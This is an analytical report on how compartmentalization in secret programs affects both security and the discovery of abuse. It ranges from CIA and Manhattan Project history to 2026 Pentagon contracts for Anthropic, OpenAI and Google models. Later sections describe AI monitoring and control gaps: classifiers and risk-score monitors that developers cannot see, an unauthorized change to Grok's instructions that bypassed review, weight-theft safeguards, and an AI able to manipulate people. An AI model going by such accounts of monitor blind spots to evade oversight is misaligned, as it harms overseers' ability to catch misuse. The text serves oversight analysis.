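CIA Director Schlesinger's order is some of the best evidence of what employees already knew. According to *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, a history of US counterintelligence, the inspector general gave him a list in May 1973 that included both CHAOS and the mail opening. The agency could quickly identify its most embarrassing secrets once the director asked. The list was also kept secret, but in December 1974 Seymour Hersh of The New York Times reported on the CIA's illegal domestic activities. President Ford then appointed the Rockefeller Commission, which also publicized MKULTRA, according to The Black Vault.

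Newcomers did not always expose abuses. In August 1971 a new chief of the CIA's mail-opening project worried that his staff had endangered the agency by opening a letter from Senator Church. He suggested removing politicians' mail from the files and telling the staff to stop collecting it. His superiors decided to keep opening such letters when they turned up by chance and to store the copies in a separate file in a safe. This addressed only the danger to the agency.

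### What exposed abuses cannot prove

Like the three scandals in Grimes's estimate, these six cases all became public, so they cannot show how often people discover secret abuses. There could have been only six such abuses in total, or 600 with 99% still hidden.

The delays are also biased, because the table can include only abuses that have become public. The four American secret programs took between 7 and about 22 years to reach the public, but an abuse that began in 1990 and was still secret would already have lasted longer than any of them. The average delay for all secret abuses is probably longer than the average in the table.

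Gottlieb destroyed most of MKULTRA's files in 1973 with Helms's approval. The single copy of the 1963 inspection survived, and in 1977 the CIA found boxes of financial papers that he had missed because they were stored with budget records. If he had destroyed those too, MKULTRA would look like a much smaller program. Abuses that left fewer records, or whose victims never learned what had happened to them, are less likely to have come to light. Misuse of an AI system would also be harder to discover if the misuser left no logs of what the system had done.

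The cases are also less independent than they look. CHAOS, the mail opening and MKULTRA all became public within about six months, through the same newspaper report and the investigations that followed. By then the Vietnam War and Watergate had made journalists and Congress unusually suspicious of secret agencies. Without Watergate, all three might have stayed hidden much longer. In effect there are four exposures: the burglary in 1971, the Tuskegee story in 1972, the CIA revelations of 1974–75 and Pasechnik's defection in 1989.

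The set is still enough to show that a secret can stay hidden for a long time even when hundreds of people share it, and that an abuse can continue after internal inspectors have seen it. It also shows that people outside a strict compartment can become suspicious, since CIA managers who had not been briefed on CHAOS helped question it.

### Did people fail to see the abuses, or fail to act?

Secrecy may have delayed the discovery of these abuses, or people may have known about them and not acted. The dates help to distinguish these explanations. A long delay before anyone objected suggests that people could not see the abuse or did not regard it as abuse, while a long delay after that suggests that objections did not lead to action.

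CHAOS fits the second reading better. CIA officers were objecting within about two years, and the public didn't find out for another five. Isolation probably hid the domestic use of agents from Helms, but the main problem was that he overruled the people who complained.

Of the American cases, MKULTRA best supports the first reading. Most contributors saw only one grant or one experiment, and ten years passed before inspectors recommended ending the tests on unwitting subjects. However, the narcotics agents and the two officers in charge knew about those tests and continued them.

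**Mail opening** fits the second reading for the officers involved and the first for the Post Office and two CIA directors. It was the clearest case of inspectors seeing an abuse without stopping it. The Church Committee noted at its 1975 hearing that the program continued despite harsh criticism from the inspector general's own investigators.

Within the FBI, COINTELPRO also fits the second reading. The bureau's secrecy mattered mainly because it kept the victims, the courts and the press from finding out.

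It is hard to tell how much compartmentalization explains the silence of Biopreparat's employees. Cover stories kept many of them from understanding their work, but those who did understand lived in a police state and may have been too afraid to talk. Some also believed that their country needed the weapons. Pasechnik's silence before 1989 is consistent with all of these explanations.

The Tuskegee study must fit the second reading, because it was not secret. Schatz's letter, among the earliest known objections, came at least 18 years after penicillin became the standard treatment. The public learned of the study less than six years after Buxtun first complained.

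That last figure is weak evidence of what secrecy adds. The public learned of MKULTRA about 12 years after its inspectors recommended stopping the tests, and of the mail opening about 13 years after the first inspection. CHAOS does not fit the pattern, since it became public about five years after the first known dissent. Buxtun could ask for the documents and show them to a reporter without breaking secrecy laws, while a CIA officer who did the same could have gone to prison. The two readings therefore overlap, because secrecy can both keep people from recognizing an abuse and stop those who do recognize it from acting.

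The inspectors all worked for a director who could ignore their advice, and in the mail case that director, Helms, had himself approved the project's expansion years earlier. Congress did not create a presidentially appointed, Senate-confirmed inspector general at the CIA until 1989. So the inspectors' failures from 1957 to 1972 are good evidence about inspectors who depend on the officials they inspect, but weaker evidence about independent ones.

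## What does compartmentalization protect, and at what cost?

Compartmentalization protects a program from people already inside it. Guards and background checks keep many spies out, but some pass the checks, and some loyal employees later become angry, careless or short of money. If each employee can reach only a small part of the program, any one of them can give away only that part. The same limit applies to a hacker who steals an employee's password.

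The need-to-know rule also does not depend on security officers predicting who will turn disloyal, which they have often got wrong. Critics of secrecy have to answer this argument even if every abuse they cite is real, because most secret programs are probably lawful and many have capable enemies.

### What one person could reach

Three American leaks show how much the damage from a leak depends on the leaker's access. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst near Baghdad, gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents. Her job was to study threats in Iraq, but from her computer she could also access some 250,000 State Department cables from embassies around the world and about 90,000 military reports from Afghanistan. If she had only had access to material on Iraq, the leak would have been roughly half the size, and few foreign governments would have appeared in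 it.

Edward Snowden was a contractor who helped run the NSA's computers in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee later estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents in 2013, a figure he disputes. Because system administrators keep the machines working, they can often open files from many compartments without being formally granted access to any of them. The NSA had controlled their access less carefully than that of the people authorized to read the files.

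After the leak, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced that two people would have to be present for sensitive administrative work. He also planned to replace about 90% of the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators with automation. Both measures make theft harder, but the two-person rule adds a witness to each task, while automation removes about 900 people who might notice something wrong.

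Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that the unit had given its technicians classified briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings made it less clear who needed to know what. Several supervisors noticed him reading intelligence unrelated to his job and failed to report it properly.

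Narrower access would have reduced all three leaks, but it would also have kept some wrongdoing hidden. Manning's documents recorded cases in which US forces did not investigate the abuse of detainees by Iraqi forces. Snowden's revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized this collection. Manning and Snowden also released much material that exposed no abuse. Teixeira's leak exposed no abuse at all, and he seems mainly to have wanted to impress his friends.

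### What the walls hid before September 11

Giving people too little access to information can also harm security. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the CIA had known since January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, held a US visa. In March 2000 the agency learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not get either man onto a watchlist until late August 2001. Less than three weeks later, both helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

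In August, an FBI agent in New York investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole asked to join the search for Mihdhar. FBI headquarters refused, citing the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases. The Commission found that those rules were looser than the officials involved had thought.

According to the Commission, need-to-know assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The agent could not request the CIA's file in 2000 because he did not know it existed. The same problem makes misuse harder to recognize, because the official who draws up an access list rarely knows which lawyer or engineer will later have the fact needed to recognize it.

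The case is an imperfect test of compartmentalization, because the CIA could have put the two men on a watchlist earlier and nobody can show that better sharing would have stopped the attacks. But the Commission's call for more sharing was influential. The State Department made its cables available on a military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use, and Manning copied them from there. The department then disconnected its database from the network, which reduced the risk of another leak but made it harder again for agencies to share information.

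### Groves's rule in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the secret American project to build the atomic bomb, is the closest precedent for a government-led AGI project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from September 1942, wanted each worker to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, he thought this helped efficiency as well as security, because it kept people on their own tasks.

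The Army applied the rule to almost everything. It divided blueprints so that no one person could infer the purpose of a plant, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Staff at one uranium plant got a plausible but false account of what they were making. In June 1943 Groves agreed with the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories on what the two sites could tell each other. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and barred them from sharing the project's timetable.

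Investigators found no German or Japanese spying on the project during the war. This is only weak evidence that the rule worked, since the two countries may not have tried very hard. But the Soviet Union, then an American ally, was receiving information from the project's Berkeley laboratory by early 1943 and from its Chicago laboratory by 1944. American agents discovered both spy groups and removed the suspects.

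The spies at Los Alamos went undetected until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, had been helping the Soviets since 1941. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, approached them in 1944. Both men worked on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes, and both passed on what they knew about it, so Moscow could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. Another spy, the Army machinist David Greenglass, understood much less and could provide only crude sketches of parts.

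Los Alamos was more open than the rest of the project. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific talks, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes as an exception for the site's top scientists. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* adds that scientists with white badges could attend lectures where Oppenheimer discussed the project's main problems.

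This openness probably helped Fuchs and Hall learn more, but they would have known a lot about implosion even under the strictest version of Groves's rule, because they worked on it. Need-to-know offers little protection against spies whose work requires the secret, and people with that access are the ones a foreign intelligence service most wants to recruit.

### Did the rule delay the bomb?

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, thought compartmentalization had seriously harmed the atomic bomb project. He told Congress after the war that scientists could have realized 18 months earlier that they were able to make enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in one type of bomb. He said nobody had put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

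*Proposed Conversation with Bush*, a 1944 memo by Leo Szilard, describes one cost of compartmentalization. At Columbia University, he and Enrico Fermi were studying how uranium atoms split, while Harold Urey's group worked on separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. From the fall of 1940, officials prohibited free discussion between such groups. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but did not realize that separated uranium could produce a small bomb. A few British physicists who could discuss both subjects did realize it, and Britain told the US government in mid-1941.

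The example is convincing, but the 18-month figure is less so. Less than a year passed between the ban and the British message. Szilard could reach 18 months by counting until the spring of 1942, when the project began to expand rapidly, but in his memo he also blames inadequate funding up to December 1941. Groves did not take over until September 1942, so this delay came from restrictions that preceded his.

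Other scientists complained that compartmentalization hindered their work. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month and compared working under the policy to doing a difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, asked in December 1942 for more people to be free of the restrictions. James Franck, another physicist in Chicago, accepted after the war that the Army had needed to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time. British officials suspected that the Americans were also using the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them.

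### Where Szilard's petition could circulate

In July 1945, Szilard petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. A president's decision to use a weapon in a declared war is not misuse as defined here, but the petition shows how access can affect dissent.

In a cover letter for his petition, Szilard wrote that the project's workers "alone are in a position to form an opinion" because the public knew nothing of the choice (Mitchell, *The First Nuclear Protest*). But many of those workers did not know they were making a bomb, so they could not consider signing. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) concludes that Groves's rule left relatively few people at each site who knew enough to sign.

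The petition was most successful in Chicago, where Szilard worked. Sixty-nine colleagues there signed the final version with him, according to the introduction to *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) on a website of historical documents. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it on the grounds that it implied the United States had a usable bomb. The objection was reasonable, but it would apply to almost any protest about the use of a secret weapon, since the protest has to mention the weapon.

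At Los Alamos, where the scientists knew the most about the bomb, the petition did not circulate. Edward Teller had planned to collect signatures there, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not interfere in politics. Groves held the petition until August, and an assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret. Truman never saw it. Wider access would have created more potential signers, but it would not have overcome Oppenheimer's influence or Groves's control over whether the petition reached the President.

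Security staff had been watching Szilard for years by then. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* says that in October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern him as an "enemy alien", but did not send it. When security officials recommended ending the surveillance in June 1943, Groves insisted on continuing it, although it had found nothing. Szilard argued openly with his superiors, while Fuchs and Hall kept quiet and escaped detection. An agency that treats criticism as a sign of disloyalty can easily watch the wrong people.

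### Kept from Congress but not from Moscow

In his AI Futures Project essay against training AGI in secret, Daniel Kokotajlo writes that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is mostly right, though a few members of Congress did find out. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the project needed at least $600 million for the 1945 budget year, too much to hide easily in the Army's ordinary funds, so officials briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators in June.

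In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who had heard rumors of waste, refused to approve money for the Manhattan Project without more information. He and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee toured the project's Tennessee site that May. In all, 12 of the 531 members of Congress were told about the project, and all 12 had a leadership post or some influence over the budget.

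The need-to-know rule was more effective against Congress than against spies, because members of Congress had to ask officials for information and could be refused, while the spy Klaus Fuchs received it through his job. Groves applied the rule to members of Congress as he did to everyone else, and overseeing the project did not count as a job that required access until the project needed their votes.

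Kokotajlo's comparison leaves out Germany, the enemy the secrecy was originally meant to defeat. It also gives little indication of how much more the Soviets would have learned under looser rules. He expects China to learn what a secret American AGI project can do whether or not the public does, but he allows that China might not have the model itself, which is a crucial distinction for AI.

### Stealing an AI model

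After Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, which took four years of enormous effort. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computer chips to run it. Harris and Harris, whose company Gladstone AI studies AI and national security, point out that such a theft would immediately erase the developer's lead in training. The thief might move ahead by adding its own discoveries, though the developer could still have more chips to run the model on.

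In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, listed 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security. The highest level should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. They thought this level was out of reach at the time and would require government help. Their advice included keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and reducing the number of people with access, which amounts to compartmentalization.

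Some developers have since moved in that direction. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under a stricter security standard that included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. These limits help because a large model's weights are an enormous file, which takes longer to copy out at a restricted speed. Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

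Harris and Harris describe much worse security. A former OpenAI researcher told them about a flaw that would have let any employee copy the weights undetected, and said managers left it unfixed for months. Other insiders told them that states were regularly stealing leading models. These sources too are unnamed, and some may have had grievances against their employers.

Better-documented cases mostly involve methods or a model's answers rather than weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese firms. The next month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own systems on them. Internal compartments would not stop this second kind of copying, because it requires only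 a customer account.

Methods are harder to protect because people can carry them in their heads. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight might make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. A rival with that insight could train a $10 billion model for $1 billion. Telling fewer researchers about each insight would help protect it, but could repeat the problem Szilard described, in which two people each have half of an idea. Harris and Harris accept that tighter security would slow research and want the government to help pay for tools that make security less disruptive.

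The security argument is therefore strongest for weights, and restricting access to them does little to weaken oversight. An employee cannot learn whom an agency is spying on from the weights. Testers need to run the model to look for hidden behavior, but they can do so without being able to copy it. Hiding how the model is used weakens oversight more, because insiders need that information to recognize misuse. The information may also need protection, since a leaked list of surveillance targets could warn the targets or expose an informant.

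### Comparing the risk of spies with the loss of witnesses

The earlier model of a 200-person program can be extended to spies. Suppose each employee has a 0.5% chance of being one, so the program has one spy on average. If access is independent and, as before, 5% of those who know all three facts needed to recognize misuse act on them, the chances are:

| Share of staff each fact reaches (*q*) | A spy knows any given fact | A single spy knows all three | An insider recognizes misuse and acts |
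|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | Above 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 12% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.8% | 8% |

Compartments work extremely well when a secret is valuable only as a whole. Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.2 cuts the chance that a single spy knows the whole secret from 63% to 0.8%. A security officer could fairly say that compartments stop spies for the same reason they leave fewer witnesses to misuse.

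But model weights are a single secret, and a thief who gets them needs nothing else. The second column therefore applies, and there the same change cuts the risk only from 63% to 18%. Compartments still help, but they reduce the number of witnesses much faster than they reduce the risk of theft. Restricting access only to the weights, and not to information about their use, would avoid most of the loss of witnesses.

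A foreign intelligence service can also combine reports from several agents, as the Soviets did with Fuchs and Hall, while the program's rules forbid honest employees to compare what they know. At *q* = 0.2, if all the spies pool their facts, the chance that their service learns all three rises from 0.8% to about 2%. That is still low, so the security benefit is real. These figures are invented, and a program that foreign spies targeted heavily could face a much higher risk.

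### Gladstone AI's plan

Harris and Harris want much stricter security and much stronger oversight. Their proposed AGI project would be in remote places, and its security staff would continuously monitor employees' communications and sometimes inspect their personal phones. They note that work such as RAND's focuses on theft more than sabotage. An attack that destroyed a secure data center could force the project to move to a less secure one, where the weights would be easier to steal.

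To limit the power of the small group in charge, they propose that:

- leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI each have to approve major decisions
- an oversight team talks directly to researchers, rather than relying on what managers pass on
- researchers have whistleblower protections and a duty to report problems
- nobody uses the AI alone once it becomes persuasive enough to manipulate people
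- the project can stop if its security or oversight is failing

The direct conversations are probably the most useful of these for recognizing misuse. Harris and Harris were told repeatedly that AI companies' policy teams filter what the government hears, and a project's leaders could similarly filter what its overseers hear. But the plan does not fully explain how staff could speak freely while security officers read their messages. If the officers reported to the leaders, the leaders could learn from the monitoring who had complained. Groves's surveillance of Szilard suggests this concern is realistic.

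The plan also leaves hard questions open, including how many people should approve a decision and which decisions count as major. Harris and Harris acknowledge that nobody has experience designing oversight for such a project. They want these checks in place before the project produces very powerful AI, because the people in control might later block them.

### Dividing power as well as knowledge

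Defenders of compartmentalization can also argue that dividing a program makes misuse harder. If one team controls the training data, another the code and a third the final release, an official who wants to make a model secretly loyal may need help from all three. This is separation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups similarly recommends security that even senior executives cannot bypass.

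Banks have long relied on separating duties. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank in Singapore, also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, so he could hide his losses. They reached £827 million and destroyed the bank in 1995. Keeping the two jobs separate would have made the losses much harder to hide.

Separating duties does not always prevent misuse. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, did not control the back office, but he had worked alongside it and knew how its checks operated. The bank discovered his unauthorized trades in 2008, after they had set off more than 70 alerts. Staff who looked into the alerts had accepted his explanations, often without understanding his trades, and the bank lost about €4.9 billion.

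An AI company has already had a small failure of this kind. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization and bypassed its review process. It promised new checks to prevent employees from doing this again. Users noticed within hours because Grok's answers were public, but if someone changed the instructions of a classified model, there might be nobody outside the program to notice.

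Required approval has a major advantage over relying on witnesses because misuse stops if the approver does nothing, without anyone having to speak up. Refusing to sign is also less frightening than calling a journalist, since the approver breaks no law and can just ask for more information.

Suppose an illegitimate change needs three signatures and each approver independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all three sign is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If two of them see only a reference number and sign whatever arrives, the chance rises to 50%. If the official behind the change picked all three for their loyalty, the chance is close to 100%.

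### When division stops a misuser

The NSA surveillance program begun in 2001 shows how a required signature can fail as a safeguard. Attorney General Ashcroft knew too little about the program to provide a real check when he first signed, and when Comey later refused to sign, the President went ahead with his own lawyer's signature instead.

Imagine that the agency director in the threat-ranking example needs a second person to approve each list before the AI will process it. The effect depends on the details:

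| Arrangement | What the second person sees | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed; staff know only their own parts | A fragment | The director can act alone, with few witnesses |
| Approval needed, but names and purpose are hidden | A reference number | The approval looks like a safeguard but stops little |
| Approval needed from someone the director can replace | The names and the legal basis | Misuse is slower, and the director creates a witness by replacing the approver |
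| Approval needed from someone outside the director's control, and the software enforces it | The names and the legal basis | Misuse requires the approver's help, deception or a way around the software |

Compartments divide knowledge, but on their own they leave the director with the power to use the whole system. Separation of duties divides that power between two people, and it works only if the second person knows enough to judge the request. A program can therefore be highly compartmentalized and have almost no protection against its own leaders.

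Nuclear launch procedures are an imperfect model for approving requests to an AI system. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, and the only choices are whether to fire and at what. As Harris and Harris note, people can give an AI system almost any instruction, so an approver has far more to check. Nobody could carefully review every request to a system that handles thousands a day. An approver might have to concentrate on certain kinds, such as requests for new lists of people or changes to the model itself, and someone misusing the system would try to disguise their requests as other kinds.

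Adding informed approvers creates some risk of leaks. If 10 people know a secret and each has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one is a spy is about 4.9%. Adding three approvers raises it to 6.3%, a small increase compared with opening the secret to all 200 staff, which would raise it to 63%. The approvers need to see only the request and its legal basis, not the weights.

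## What can AI developers' staff see of classified use today?

Some of the people who might notice misuse of a classified AI program are engineers at the companies that supply the models. They understand the models better than most government officials do, and an agency director cannot promote or fire them. In 2026, however, most of these engineers could see little or nothing of how the Pentagon used their models on classified networks. How much they could see depended on where the model ran and what the contract allowed.

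Even without government secrecy, technology companies have sometimes kept employees from learning what their work was for.

### Dragonfly and Project Maven

In August 2018 The Intercept, an investigative news site, revealed that Google was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. The search engine would have hidden results about human rights and peaceful protest, and a prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers. According to the site, only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked on its privacy review, said executives shut the privacy and security reviewers out of important meetings. Google replied that it never cut such reviews short.

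About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter complaining that "we do not have the information required to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work. Some of the reviewers also lacked information, and could not use their considerable power over Dragonfly until they learned from a journalist what was happening. The Intercept later reported that privacy staff had learned from its articles that Dragonfly's engineers were studying real searches, which Google had collected through a Chinese website it owned. The privacy staff objected, the engineers lost access to the data, and most of the work stopped. In July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had ended the project.

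The Intercept reported in 2019 that gig workers had labeled images for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to identify objects in drone footage, without knowing who would use the images or why. Software needs thousands of labeled examples before it can recognize a car from above, and Google got some of them through a company called Figure Eight. Some of the workers earned as little as $1 an hour. Someone drawing boxes around cars cannot tell from the task whether the images are for a military program or a traffic survey.

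Google's own engineers, unlike the gig workers, knew what they were being asked to support, and they achieved more. After news of the Maven contract spread in early 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers also refused to build an air-gapped system (one with no connection to outside networks), which Google needed to compete for more sensitive military work. The gig workers did not know there was anything to refuse.

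### Secrecy about new models

AI companies also limit what employees can learn about unreleased models. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal rules because it feared foreign rivals would copy its work. Under a practice called "tenting", staff working on the model later released as o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space.

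This is much like reading someone into a government compartment, except that an employee who broke the rules would usually lose their job rather than lose a clearance or go to prison. The rules protect trade secrets about how a model works and what it can do. They don't directly hide what customers do with the model, but an engineer who doesn't know its abilities would find it hard to guess how someone might misuse it.

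### Microsoft learned about its customer from journalists

In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Three months later, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

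After the articles appeared, Microsoft began another review, and in September it cut off some of the storage and AI services it provided to an Israeli military unit. Its investigators found support for parts of the story in Microsoft's own business records, including emails and financial statements. They did not read the customer's data. Brad Smith, the company's president, acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

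Even before the articles were published, an employee could have noticed from Microsoft's records that a spy agency was renting an enormous amount of storage, but the amount alone would not have shown that it was for intercepted phone calls. The Guardian also reported that executives worried whether some employees in Israel had been fully open about what they knew. A supplier's staff are not always independent of the customer, particularly if they sympathize with its mission.

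Even so, Microsoft ran the data centers, and no customer's secrecy rules stopped it from investigating or publishing its findings. It might lack these advantages in a classified US program.

### Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms specifically prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

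The company had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in April, states that once Claude was running on classified Pentagon systems, the company could not access the model, see how officials used it, change it, or shut it down. Some Anthropic engineers had security clearances, but only the Pentagon could give them access to a deployed model, and they would work on the Pentagon's tasks under its supervision.

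According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a parallel case, Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score. The tool could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. A record of suspicious requests may therefore have existed that no one at the company could read.

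Anthropic had a strong interest in convincing the judges of this, because the government was accusing it of seeking a veto over military operations. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence in California. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in the appeals court the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Anthropic's account is therefore the best supported of the three companies' accounts.

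The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. Congress had created that label mainly to address foreign sabotage.

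One of the Pentagon's complaints was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that this had worsened their "hostile posture". He later explained that an Anthropic executive had commented on an operation to a company that supplied the Pentagon with software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law, ethics or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use of its technology, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

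A supplier that cannot see prompts has to ask how its model is being used. In this case, the Pentagon cited such a question as evidence that the supplier was a security risk, so employees at other AI companies now have a good commercial reason not to ask.

### OpenAI says it can check for prohibited uses

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three bans: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company claims its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

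Three of those safeguards affect what its staff might see:

- The models run only in the cloud, and never on equipment such as a drone.
- OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, which are automated programs that check how people are using a model.
- Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that the Pentagon respects the bans. If so, it has a major advantage over Anthropic, which had only a promise. But the announcement does not explain who receives a classifier's warning, whether that person can read the prompt that triggered it, or what happens if the Pentagon disagrees with it. "In the loop" could mean that a researcher reviews suspicious requests every day or attends a monthly meeting about the model's performance.

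In a memo to his staff that The Information published, Amodei called the safety measures "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so he was not neutral, but OpenAI has an equally obvious interest in defending the deal.

The contract's wording also makes some violations hard to identify. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause on March 2 barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Suppose an analyst asks the model to summarize a year of someone's travel and purchases. A classifier could recognize this as surveillance, but the prompt might not show whether the person is American, whether the analyst knew it, or whether a court had approved the search.

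According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This limit may matter more. If the Pentagon keeps to it, the deal excludes the agency that ran the warrantless surveillance program of 2001, and OpenAI's employees would see nothing of what the NSA did with other companies' models.

### Google accepted fewer controls

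In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees urged the company to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The number of signatories soon passed 600. According to *Google's Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations*, they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents.

Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon anyway. The Information first reported its terms, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full details are classified. The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides reportedly agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", which is weaker than a ban.

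The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that Google apparently has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its own. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner complains that the company is relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

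A Google spokesperson defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security and said the company was providing access to its commercial models, including on its own infrastructure, with standard terms. If a model runs on Google's computers, some employees could in principle see how much the Pentagon uses it. But the reported terms do not establish that anyone at Google can read the prompts, and the employees who signed the letter clearly did not expect to be able to.

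The employees had won a similar fight over Maven in 2018, but this time Google could point to competitors that had already accepted classified work.

### Comparing the three arrangements

Officials who use these systems can see their own prompts and the answers. The table shows what is publicly known about the companies' side.

| | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Hidden from the company | Checked by OpenAI's classifiers; unclear which staff can read them | Unclear |
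| Targets | Hidden | Visible only if the prompt names them and staff can read it | Unclear |
| Legal authority | No known access | No known access | No known access |
| Power to stop a use | None after deployment | Can adjust classifiers or end the contract, by its own account | No right to veto lawful decisions |
| Basis for these entries | Court evidence that the government did not rebut | OpenAI's own description | Press reports about a classified contract |

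None of the companies is known to receive the legal opinions or court orders behind a particular use. Their staff might learn what the system is doing, and perhaps against whom, but they would have to take the legal basis on trust. An insider usually needs all three facts to recognize misuse.

### What could cleared staff recognize?

A cleared engineer from OpenAI could be a valuable witness in some cases. Suppose the director in the invented threat-ranking program asked the engineer to help improve the rankings. The engineer might have to read sample prompts, and could then notice that the people in them were protest organizers and question whether the program was really looking for foreign terrorists. The engineer would also be more likely than an official to notice that someone had changed the model's instructions or disabled a filter.

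The director could easily avoid this by asking for help only with harmless examples. The engineer might then spend months improving the program without seeing a real name. A safety researcher who received only weekly totals of classifier warnings would have even less information.

OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of cleared employees, but the model used earlier can show how much their access would matter. Suppose 10 of them work on a program, and each has a 5% chance of acting on misuse he or she understands.

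| What the 10 employees can see | Chance that at least one recognizes misuse and acts |
|---|---|
| All three facts | 40% |
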